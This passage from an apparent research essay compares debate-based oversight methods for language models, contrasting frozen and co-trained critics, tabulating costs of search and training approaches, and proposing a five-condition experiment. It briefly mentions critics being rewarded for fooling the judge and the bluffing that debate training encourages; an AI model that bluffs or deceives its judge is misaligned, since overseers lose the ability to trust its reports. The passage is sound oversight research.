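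A co-trained critic that shares the proposer's weights can also use any new mathematics the proposer learns, even if it learns nothing about how to criticise. A frozen critic doesn't gain this knowledge, so it falls behind as the proposer improves. The benefit that Kenton and colleagues attribute to training the critic might therefore come partly from keeping its knowledge up to date.

The critics' instructions may also have contributed. Arcadia Alignment's critic was not allowed to concede. A frozen critic with the default instructions from the DeepMind experiments would have kept conceding, because no reward would have trained it to attack.

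The effect of private reasoning is harder to judge. Arcadia Alignment's critics had none, so selection could favour critiques with fewer false starts. Private reasoning would have improved the ordinary critiques, which would have reduced the benefit of selection. But it might also have produced more decisive counterexamples, which would have made selection more valuable.

A difference between the judges is a less likely explanation. When Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason before answering, as the judge in the DeepMind runs did, optimising the critic still had little effect.

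Differences between the tasks probably mattered more. A failing input proves that a program is wrong, but a flawed step in a mathematics solution doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong. A better critic also had more room to improve accuracy on the DeepMind problems, because an ordinary critic had already brought accuracy near its ceiling on two of Arcadia Alignment's three tasks.

Averaging and pressure seem the most likely explanations, because both would make a fixed critic look adequate in search and inadequate over a long training run. The training evidence is thin, though, because Kenton and colleagues mention the frozen-critic runs only briefly, together with runs that allowed draws, and give no accuracy figures for the frozen-critic runs.

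### Who adapts, and at what cost

The methods differ in which parts of the debate can change and whether a change on one question affects the others.

| Method | Who adapts | To what | Across which questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates at the starting point (Elasky and colleagues) | Nobody | Nothing | None | About 2 to 6 cents per debate, plus the answer |
| Best-of-16 for each speech (Khan and colleagues) | Both debaters, by selection | The judge's view of each draft | Each separately | 96 usable drafts per debate |
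| Nested best-of-n (Arcadia Alignment) | Any role, by selection | The judge and sampled replies | Each separately | About $25 per question, or $500 with rebuttals |
| Rewriting instructions (Biddulph and colleagues) | The instructions | Rewards on practice tasks | All that use the instructions | Repeated attempts and rewrites, no weight updates |
| Self-play on assigned answers (Arnesen and colleagues) | One model arguing both sides | The judge and its opponent | All, through the weights | 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions |
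| Training with an external check (Wu and colleagues) | Proposer and critic | The check and each other | All, through the weights | 48,000 to 76,800 checks for eight-sentence biographies |
| Debate training (Wells and colleagues) | Proposer and critic | The judge and each other | All, through the weights | About $250 per 100 steps |
| Debate training (Kenton and colleagues) | Proposer and critic, with shared weights | The judge and each other | All, through the weights | More steps than training without a critic, at a quarter of the learning rate |

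Search can take more model calls than training. Full trees for 28 questions would take about 1.47 million calls to the debater model with rebuttals, or 71,400 without them. A 100-step training run of four-turn debates, as Wells and colleagues set it up, generates about 307,000 pieces of text, including private reasoning. Training also has to update the weights, and the dollar figures compare a commercial model with a much smaller open one.

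The stronger reasons for using search are practical. A researcher can run it on a commercial model without access to the weights. One tree also covers many levels of pressure, while training needs another run for every new setting. And because search has no learning rate, a badly chosen one can't be the reason it fails.

### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether the critic needs training, a developer could train the same proposer on the same problems with the same judge, and change only the critic. Five conditions would separate the main explanations:

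- no critic;
- the starting critic, with one critique of each solution;
- the starting critic, with the judge's scores averaged over eight critiques;
- a critic that uses the proposer's latest weights but never trains in the critic's role;
- a co-trained critic.

Every critic should have the same instructions, word limit and private reasoning. The proposer should get the same learning rate and number of updates in each condition, so that slower learning isn't mistaken for robustness. An answer checker would measure accuracy without supplying rewards.

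Before training, the developer would run nested best-of-n on a sample of the same problems and record its prediction for each critic. During training, they would repeat the search with the latest proposer, once with the starting critic and once with the current one. If the starting critic worked well at first but failed later, Arcadia Alignment and Kenton et al. could both be right, about different stages of training.

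The final accuracies would help identify the cause. If averaging eight critiques were enough to match the co-trained critic, noise would explain most of the conflict. If the critic with the latest weights did equally well, it would mainly need up-to-date abilities, and developers could avoid rewarding it for fooling the judge. If only the co-trained critic kept the proposer accurate, search would not reproduce an essential part of debate training.

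Three runs of each condition would make 15 runs, which would cost about $3,750 at the prices Wells and colleagues paid, plus the cost of the extra critiques and repeated searches. The validation set would also have to be large. With 1,000 problems and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, which is too large to reliably detect a two-point difference like the one between debate and the judge alone. Using several thousand problems, and comparing the critics on the same ones, would make such a difference easier to detect.

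The runs would need to continue well past the point where accuracy peaks in runs without a critic. If the fixed critics still matched the co-trained one after that, developers could leave the critic untrained and avoid the bluffing that training encourages.
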